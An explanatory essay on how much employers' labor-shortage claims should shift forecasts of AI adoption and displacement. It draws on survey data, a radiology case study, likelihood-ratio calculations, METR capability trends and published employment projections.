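Bick and colleagues found AI use of 10.4% among both painters and licensed practical nurses, and 11.2% among general maintenance workers. None of the workers who draw blood or take other samples from patients, drive trucks, or prepare treatment rooms reported using AI for those tasks. Employers in these fields complained of shortages as loudly as software employers did, and some had better grounds. American nursing homes lost more than 200,000 workers in the first two years of the pandemic. Even so, firms that provide nursing and residential care use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services, according to Kent Applied.

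AI use in the construction industry as a whole looks very different from AI use in its individual trades. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that 43.5% of people working in construction used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. That is close to the average for all workers and well above the 30.5% for hotels and restaurants. The quarterly figure is noisy, and was 51.4% three months earlier. It also covers the managers, estimators and office staff who write bids and schedules. If builders report a shortage and the industry's AI use then rises, a forecaster might wrongly conclude that AI is filling the gap, even though painters are still painting by hand.

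In special education, too, high AI use can be mistaken for automation. American schools have reported a shortage of special education teachers for decades, and 70.9% of these teachers use AI, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The job involves a lot of planning and written communication, which AI can help with. That may give teachers more time for pupils, but AI can't teach a class that has no teacher.

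Even in computer-based jobs, AI use can be lower than expected. Exposure scores predict that about 61% of medical secretaries use AI, but only 16.8% do. Patient records are confidential and mistakes can be serious, so an employer may forbid AI even for work it could do well.

These surveys mostly leave out farms, and the Census survey excludes them. Chatbots are little use for field work, and adoption there depends on whether a machine can handle the particular crop, as it did after the Bracero program ended. Machines that recognize and spray individual weeds already use AI. A robot that picks soft fruit must find it behind leaves, avoid bruising it, and cost less than a picker's wage.

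In some occupations, employers rarely complained of shortages and few workers use AI. Only 7.6% of receptionists use it, for example. That low figure does not show that their jobs are safe, because Bick and colleagues could survey only people who still had them. If a clinic replaces its receptionist with an automated phone system, AI has landed but no receptionist reports using it. The share of workers using AI is therefore a good guide to where AI assists people, but a poor guide to where it replaces them.

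A labor shortage can even hinder AI adoption when the missing workers are the ones who would install it. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. Adoption was lower where more firms reported problems such as a lack of expertise, a lack of data or incompatible software. It was also lower where workers over 50 predominated, although this pattern was weaker in industries highly exposed to AI. The age finding weakens the case that aging will bring AI into offices as it brought robots into factories.

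### Radiology

Radiologists examine X-rays and other scans for signs of disease. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. The prediction seemed reasonable because scans are digital, there are millions of past cases to learn from, and a biopsy or a later scan can often show whether a reading was right.

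Hospitals have since bought a lot of AI and kept looking for radiologists. According to Deena Mousa's 2025 article in *Works in Progress*, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, and training programs offered a record 1,208 places that year. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, told *The New York Times* in 2025 that it had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and more than 250 AI models. Hinton conceded to the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly.

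The shortage of radiologists is easier to establish for some countries than others. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists reported a 30% shortfall in 2023, but measured it against need, not funded vacancies. In the United States, Mousa reports that radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, up 48% in ten years. Average hourly pay in American private industry rose by about 45% over the same period, so radiologists' relative pay barely increased, which is weak evidence of a shortage by Blank and Stigler's test. But training a radiologist takes more than a decade and training places are limited, so even very high pay can't add many radiologists quickly.

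Three things have kept AI from replacing radiologists. Most cleared models look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist must notice anything wrong, including problems nobody was looking for. Someone must also be legally responsible for the diagnosis, and insurers and regulators usually expect that to be a doctor. Finally, reading images took up only 36% of radiologists' time in one study that Mousa cites, and the rest went to tasks such as advising other doctors, talking to patients and teaching.

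If AI cut reading time by a fifth, it would save about 7% of a radiologist's working time, since reading takes up 36% of it. If the number of scans then grew by 4% a year and the rest of the job stayed the same, the extra reading would cancel out the saving in a little under six years. If the rest of the job grew at the same rate, that would take about two years. Faster readings may also lead doctors to order more scans, as happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images.

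A forecaster relying on the shortage claim would have correctly predicted that hospitals would adopt AI early. But the AI did not fill vacant posts, and demand for radiologists kept growing. More capable models that could write a full report on any scan would save more time, and the legal requirement for a doctor would then matter more.

### Are young workers losing out?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that after ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development and customer service, fell by about 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations was broadly stable, and pay changed little. The study is the strongest evidence against what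 employers often say, that AI will spare existing staff and only take jobs they cannot fill.

The study compared occupations within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole company cannot explain the gap, but a collapse in demand for one kind of worker could. Technology firms had hired heavily in 2021, and rising interest rates then made expansion expensive. The study also lacked data on which firms used AI. It relied on exposure scores, which can disagree. Kharazian and colleagues cite a comparison in which computer programmers were in the 99th percentile on one score and the 88th on another.

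Kharazian and colleagues tried to fill that gap in June 2026 by matching Ramp's payment records for 21,559 American firms with employment histories from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter if it spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Over the following two years, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee had an estimated 10.2% more staff, and 12.0% more entry-level staff, than they would have had without adopting AI. The other adopters showed no detectable change.

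Firms that adopted AI were already larger and growing faster, so Kharazian and colleagues compared them with firms that would adopt later and eventually spend at a similar rate. This comparison removes some of the bias, but a start-up that has just raised money may buy AI and hire people in the same month without either causing the other. The gains were also concentrated in the information sector, so they are weak evidence about banks or call centers.

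The two findings can both be true. In a hypothetical group of 100 young programmers, 20 work at firms that use AI heavily. If those firms expand their junior staff by 12% while total employment of young programmers falls by 16%, the number at heavy users rises to about 22 and the number at other firms falls from 80 to about 62. Firms that use AI well could be taking business from the rest, or the rest could be cutting juniors for other reasons. Neither a study of firms nor a study of occupations can show on its own both what happened to a whole occupation and which firms were responsible.

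Surveys of employers find that AI has had little effect on total employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites Census Bureau survey questions from the winter of 2025–26, in which 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Only 10.1% of firms using AI said it had replaced a task that an employee used to do, while 16.1% had used it to replace other software or equipment. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also reported no effect on employment over the past three years, though on average they expected a 0.7% cut over the next three.

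These answers do not refute Brynjolfsson and coauthors, because a firm that hires one senior developer instead of two juniors might truthfully report little change. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the averages in the Census data and found that firms were more likely to have lost staff if they built AI into more of their business functions or invested in changing their operations around it. After accounting for those changes, they found no link between staff losses and employees' use of AI for their own tasks.

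The fall in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI is probably real, but its cause is still disputed. Either way, the shortage claims of 2021 were a poor guide for students choosing a career. Many who chose computing because employers were desperate for programmers graduated into a market with fewer openings for beginners.

### Shortages that AI creates

AI can do very little of electricians' work, but the companies building AI need them to wire data centers. The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a trade body for builders, surveyed 1,830 respondents in July and August 2026. Green (2026) reports in *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* that 28% had worked on a data center in the past year. Of those, 58% said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers and 49% reported more pressure on wages. Contractors found electricians the hardest construction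 workers to hire, followed by heating and cooling technicians, pipefitters and welders.

AGC has an interest in claiming a shortage because it lobbies on training and immigration. But more than eight in ten firms had raised base pay by at least as much as the year before, which supports the claim. Many other shortage claims lack this kind of support. AI also doesn't fully explain the complaint, since 29% of firms in the same survey said immigration enforcement had affected them directly or through their subcontractors.

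Macrina Wilkins, AGC's director of market insights, argues that higher pay cannot end the shortage because it only moves the same electricians between employers. That is largely true for a project due next year, since an electrical apprenticeship takes several years. Over a longer period, higher pay should attract more apprentices and persuade some older electricians to retire later. Until then, this looks like Arrow's dynamic shortage, because data centers are raising demand faster than new electricians can qualify.

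The effect reaches trades beyond construction. Demand for skilled labor in fire and electrical safety has almost doubled in three years, partly because of AI, according to a National Fire Protection Association survey described in *Skilled labor demand is exploding* (Burns, 2026). Respondents also said AI was making their jobs easier. A technician can use it to look up a rule or draft an inspection report, but still has to test the alarm in person.

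In these trades, the labor shortage is an effect of AI rather than a sign that automation is coming. Contractors are short of electricians because other firms are spending heavily on AI data centers. The shortage may also end without any automation. Apprentices who start in 2026 will qualify around 2030, and if data center construction has slowed by then, contractors may have more electricians than they need.

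## How much should a shortage claim change a forecast of AI adoption?

A forecast should start from the *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs in the group as a whole. According to the Census Bureau, about 25% of American firms used AI in November 2026, so 25% is a reasonable first guess for a firm the forecaster knows nothing else about. The rate for the firm's industry is a better guess, because some industries use AI far more than others.

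The base rate must use the same definition of adoption as the forecast. Carioli and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of firms used AI in at least one business function, but only about a third had extended it across the company. The Next Web (2026) reports that more than half of German firms use generative AI or expect to by the end of the year. Using the wrong one of these figures would make a forecast less accurate than ignoring every shortage claim would.

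The forecaster should then ask whether AI can do the tasks. For a use of AI that hardly any firm has tried, it helps to split the forecast in two:

chance of adoption = chance that AI can do the work in time × chance that the firm adopts it in that case

A shortage claim bears almost entirely on the second number. Labor shortages can also lead people to invent machines, as they did for American crops after 1964, but a forecast for the next year or two can ignore this effect.

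### The likelihood ratio in the German data

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is how often the evidence appears when an outcome occurs, divided by how often it appears when the outcome does not. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, because it appears equally often either way.

The German survey that compared firms' hiring trouble in 2017 with their AI use in 2019 provides the numbers for a calculation. The percentages that Carioli and colleagues report imply these counts:

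| | Adopted AI | Did not adopt AI | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a shortage | 46 | 1,049 | 1,095 |
| Reported no shortage | 40 | 1,838 | 1,878 |
| All firms | 86 | 2,887 | 2,973 |

A shortage had been reported by 46 of the 86 adopters (53.5%) and 1,049 of the 2,887 other firms (36.3%). The likelihood ratio is 53.5 / 36.3, or about 1.5.

To use the ratio, a forecaster converts the base rate into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The base rate was 86 in 2,973, or 2.9%, which gives odds of 0.030. Multiplying those odds by the unrounded ratio of 1.47 gives 0.044, which converts back to a chance of 0.044 / 1.044, or 4.2%. So a reported shortage raised the chance of adoption from 2.9% to 4.2%, and about 96% of the firms that reported one did not adopt AI in that period.

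With a base rate of 30%, which is closer to today's figures, the odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. The same ratio raises them to 0.63, a chance of about 39%. For a firm that told the survey it had no shortage, the chance would fall to about 24%. The lower figure applies only to firms that were asked, because a firm that has made no public complaint may still be short of workers, as Amazon's internal forecast showed.

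The ratio of 1.5 is a raw association from before generative AI, and it is based on 86 adopters. With sampling error alone, the true ratio could be from about 1.2 to 1.8, which would raise the 30% forecast to between 34% and 44%.

Part of the gap also reflects firm size, so a forecaster whose base rate already accounts for the firm's size and industry should use a smaller ratio. After Carioli and colleagues controlled for such differences, a gap of 1.2 percentage points remained, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.3. Multiplying the odds by 1.3 raises a 30% forecast to about 36%.

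The ratio may have shrunk further as AI spread. The later gap of 4.2 points corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2 if 13% of the sample had adopted AI by 2024, and about 1.1 if 30% had.

### What should raise or lower the weight

No study has measured a separate ratio for each kind of shortage claim, so the figures below are judgments. They start from the German result and adjust it for the other evidence on pay, finance and motive. They assume a base rate that already accounts for industry and size.

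| Who reports a shortage | Suggested ratio | Chance of adoption, from a base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A firm with unfilled graduate posts, rising relative pay and money to invest | 1.5 to 2 | 39% to 46% |
| A firm with unfilled posts and no other known facts | 1.3 | 36% |
| A firm short only of workers without degrees, where the forecast concerns software | 1 | 30% |
| A trade association that reports a shortage nearly every year | 1 | 30% |
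| A firm that will probably get the foreign workers it is asking for | 0.8 to 1 | 26% to 30% |

The forecaster should choose one row rather than multiply the values from several. A firm's unfilled posts and rising pay are largely evidence of the same scarcity, so treating them as independent would count that scarcity twice.

Rising relative pay deserves the most weight because it suggests the shortage is real and gives employers a reason to automate. Flat pay should reduce the weight given to a shortage claim only if the employer could have raised pay and could not have automated the work instead.

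A trade association's shortage claim is weak evidence of coming automation, mainly because the association would probably have made it anyway. Suppose it reports a shortage in 95% of the years that come just before a wave of automation and in 90% of all other years. The ratio is 95 / 90, or 1.06, so the claim raises a 30% chance of a wave to only 31%. A forecaster should pay more attention when an association breaks its usual pattern, either by no longer reporting a shortage after always doing so or by reporting one for the first time. If the association wants visas or subsidies, the tests of motive described earlier apply too.

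A shortage claim can't single out the firms that will adopt AI if most firms make it. According to Xpert.Digital, 58.4% of German legal, tax and auditing firms reported staff shortages in January 2026, down from 72.7% the previous summer. If 30% of these firms were going to adopt a new AI tool, and all of that 30% reported shortages, a firm reporting a shortage would still have only a 51% chance of adopting the tool (30 out of 58.4). The actual chance would be lower because the real link between shortage claims and adoption is much weaker.

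High turnover caused by poor conditions can justify a machine under the break-even rule even if workers are plentiful. But if turnover has been high for years, as at American truckload carriers, the industry's base rate already reflects it, and this year's complaint about it should not change the forecast.

Access to capital matters most for robots. A firm that can't borrow may be unable to buy a $200,000 machine even if it is very short of staff, but it can probably afford a software subscription. The kind of technology matters too. Judging by the earlier evidence on aging and graduate vacancies, a shortage of factory workers is a reason to expect machinery but not office software.

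Licensing protects jobs in fields such as auditing and radiology, but it doesn't keep AI out. For licensed work, a forecaster can therefore leave the ratio for adoption unchanged but should lower the estimated probability of displacement.

### An accounting firm and a nursing home association

Both of these cases are invented. In the first, an accounting firm with 80 employees reports in a confidential survey that it could not fill six graduate posts. It has raised starting pay by 12% in two years, while pay in other local office jobs rose by 7%. It is profitable and has not asked the government for anything. The forecaster wants to know whether the firm will use AI to prepare most of its clients' monthly accounts by the end of 2027.

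Suitable software is already on sale, so the chance that AI can do the work is close to 1. The forecaster finds that about 40% of accounting firms of this size are on course to use it that way. The firm belongs in the top row of the table, and a ratio of 1.7 seems fair. Multiplying the odds by 1.7 raises them from 0.67 to 1.13, which raises the chance from 40% to 53%. A ratio of 1.3 would have given 46%, and a ratio of 2 would have given 57%, so even a large disagreement over the claim changes the forecast by only 11 points.

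The forecaster also asks whether the firm will employ at least 10% fewer accountants at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2026, and starts with a 15% chance. A firm with six vacancies and rising pay probably has more clients than it can serve, so it is less likely than others to cut staff. A ratio of 0.7 lowers the chance to 11%. The shortage report therefore lowers the forecast of displacement, even though it raised the forecast of adoption.

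In the second case, an association of nursing homes announces that its members are short of 4,000 care aides. It wants visas for foreign aides and higher fees from the public insurer. Turnover among aides is about 100% a year, nearby warehouses pay more, and most homes have little to invest. By the end of 2028, will at least a tenth of the homes have a robot that moves residents from bed to chair without staff help?

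The forecaster gives a 10% chance that such a robot will be on sale and approved in time. If it is, there may be a 20% chance that a tenth of the homes will have bought one. The overall chance is 10% × 20%, or 2%. The association makes this claim every year, the visas would ease the pressure, and the homes are short of money, so the ratio is about 0.9. That lowers the 20% to 18% and the overall chance to just under 2%.

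If the forecaster is wrong about all this and the ratio should be 2, the total would still be only 3.3%. A successful trial that raised the chance of a working robot from 10% to 50% would bring the total to about 9%, with no change in the shortage.

The homes may well adopt AI for tasks other than lifting and washing residents. Jungco points out in *Germany Eyes €300B AI Boost as Worker Shortage Grows* that AI cannot care for elderly patients on its own or lay bricks, but can take over the scheduling, documentation and translation around those jobs. If 35% of similar homes are on course to use AI for care notes, the forecast for these homes should also be 35%. The association claims a shortage of people to lift and wash residents, which is no reason to expect its members to buy note-taking software sooner than other homes.

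### Capability moves faster than labor supply

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold every year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, so another year at that pace would bring them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

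The supply of workers rarely changes that fast. Training takes years in many occupations, and even when a government cuts supply within months, as with truck drivers' licenses, most workers remain. This suggests that AI's capabilities mostly determine when it can take on a job, while scarcity may affect which jobs are automated first among those AI can already do or soon will.

In a hypothetical example, AI needs a horizon of 10 hours to be useful in one job and 60 hours in another. On METR's trend, the second job becomes feasible about nine months after the first. If a shortage leads employers in the second job to adopt AI a year sooner than they otherwise would, AI lands there first. But if the second job needed a horizon of 1,000 hours, it would become feasible two years after the first, and the same shortage would not change the order.

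This argument depends on a trend that may not carry over to most work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

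The horizons are less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a minor problem for a forecaster, because at 3.6 months per doubling, such a shift changes the forecast date by only about four months.

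The gap between tests and ordinary work is larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. It compares the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time in that work with the length given by extrapolating METR's trend. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. At METR's pace, that would put real work about a year and a half behind the tests. Naam also finds that the gap is growing and, if so, the delay would grow too. Staff at AI companies know the tools well, so an insurance office is likely to be further behind.

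Physical work and regulation are stronger reasons for doubt, because neither gets easier every 3.6 months. Someone has to build each robot, and a regulator has to permit it. In *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, one reason participants give for expecting more of these jobs in 2030 is that humanoid and four-legged robots are not ready for mass deployment. They also suggest that leasing could make robots affordable by 2035, which would matter most to short-staffed firms that cannot buy them outright.

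In jobs that robots would do, a shortage may end long before the robots are ready. A shortage claim made in 2026 therefore helps somewhat in forecasting the adoption of office software in 2027, but hardly at all in forecasting the adoption of robots in 2035. Aging is a better guide for the longer forecast because it can be predicted years ahead.

### How published forecasts treat labor supply

None of the best-known forecasts of AI and jobs uses reported shortages to predict adoption, and several deliberately exclude them. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. It expects health care support jobs to grow by 13.3%, largely because the population is aging, and office and administrative jobs to shrink by 4.0%, partly because of AI.

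The bureau projects the size of the labor force, but its method can't show an overall shortage. The technical note to the *Employment Projections* explains that the method assumes full employment in the final year, so any extra workers it projects become extra jobs. It also assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past, and the bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

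The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* says that subtracting projected growth in workers from projected growth in jobs does not show a labor shortage, although people still use the figures this way. One figure counts people and the other counts jobs, so a nurse who works at two hospitals is one worker but has two jobs. The bureau now also publishes AI exposure categories, and it stresses that they do not forecast growth or decline.

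In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. They told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. Their measure of labor supply was the participation rate, the share of adults who work or are looking for work. The median economist expected it to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 58.3% in 2050, or to 55.0% if AI progressed rapidly.

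To separate the effects of AI from those of aging, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which participation still fell to 59.2%. The 4.2-point difference is equivalent to about 10 million jobs. Economists mentioned aging and declining immigration mainly as drags on growth, rather than as reasons for firms to adopt AI. Most of the experts' disagreement was about what capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive, so knowing METR's trend would not settle it.

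The median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that American employment will be 1% higher in 2027 than in 2025 but 4% lower by 2035. Its forecasters expect robots to displace warehouse workers by then, although standard scores rate those jobs as having low AI exposure. To argue that AI explains the overall decline, Metaculus treats the official projection of about 3% growth as what would happen with little or no AI. That comparison accounts for aging, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of AI because the official projection already includes some job losses from it.

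Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* also reported that the most vulnerable occupations would shrink by 17.2% by 2035, while the least vulnerable would grow by 4.6%. Those groups are simply the occupations with the lowest and highest forecasts, so the gap between them doesn't show that exposure or any other factor predicts job losses.

German researchers treat supply in more detail. *The eighth wave of qualification and occupation projections (2024)*, from the federal institute for vocational training (BIBB), projects the supply of and demand for workers in 141 occupational groups up to 2040. A forecaster can use it to find occupations where supply is likely to fall behind demand, without relying on employers' claims. Hummel, Krebs and colleagues, some of them from BIBB, compared a scenario with widespread AI to a reference scenario over 15 years. They expect AI to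 eliminate or create about 1.6 million German jobs while total employment stays about the same, according to heise online's *AI to drive economic growth despite shrinking population*.

Japan's economy ministry forecasts a shortage caused by AI. In May 2025 it estimated that the country would need 4.98 million AI and robotics specialists by 2040 but have only 1.72 million, according to China Daily's *Japan projects shortage of 3.26m workers in AI, robotics by 2040* (2025). By January 2026 the projected gap was 3.39 million, according to Kwaak's *Japan estimates over 3.3m unfilled jobs requiring AI, robotics skills in 2040* (2026). The earlier estimate assumed that training would continue at its current pace for 15 years, though a gap that large should raise pay and attract more students.

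The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* comes closest to using labor shortages as a predictor. It suggests that AI may cause fewer job losses in Japan than elsewhere because of the country's chronic shortages and tradition of long-term employment. This forecast is about job losses, and it gives no reason to expect Japanese firms to adopt AI sooner or later than others.

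### Writing a question that the data can settle

"Will AI fill the shortage of bookkeepers by 2028?" is a bad forecast question. If every bookkeeper uses AI and none loses a job, one person will answer yes and another no. It is better to ask about adoption and displacement separately, and to name in advance the figures that will settle each:

- **Adoption:** What percentage of US firms in professional, scientific and technical services will report using AI in any business function, in the first results that the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey publishes in December 2027?
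- **Displacement:** By what percentage will the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in the United States change between May 2025 and May 2028, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics?

Each question needs some conditions and caveats. The Census Bureau has changed its AI question twice since late 2025, so the adoption question should quote the current wording and say what happens if the bureau changes it again. The adoption question also covers a whole sector, including firms that employ no bookkeepers. The employment figures draw on three years of surveys, so they are slow to show a sudden fall. Metaculus uses the same source and settles its questions by the 2025 definitions of each occupation, in case those definitions change.

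A fall in the number of clerks could mean that AI has displaced them or that employers cannot find replacements for those who retire. The employment statistics also include pay, which helps to distinguish the two. Clerks' pay should rise relative to other jobs if clerks have become scarce, and stagnate if employers no longer want them. The test is imperfect because a firm that keeps only its most experienced clerks will report higher average pay even if AI has replaced the rest.

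Metaculus also asks its forecasters what employment would be if AI stopped improving at about its 2026 level. The difference between that answer and the main forecast is an estimate of how much of the change in employment they attribute to further progress. But nobody can score the forecast that assumes AI stops improving unless it does.

Forecasters could also measure the missing likelihood ratio for generative AI. They would choose pairs of occupations with similar tasks, pay and AI exposure, where employers widely report a shortage in only one, and record a forecast for each. In 2028, they could count the pairs in which AI use had grown faster in the occupation with the claimed shortage. If that was true of about half the pairs, the claims would not have helped predict where AI use grew faster.
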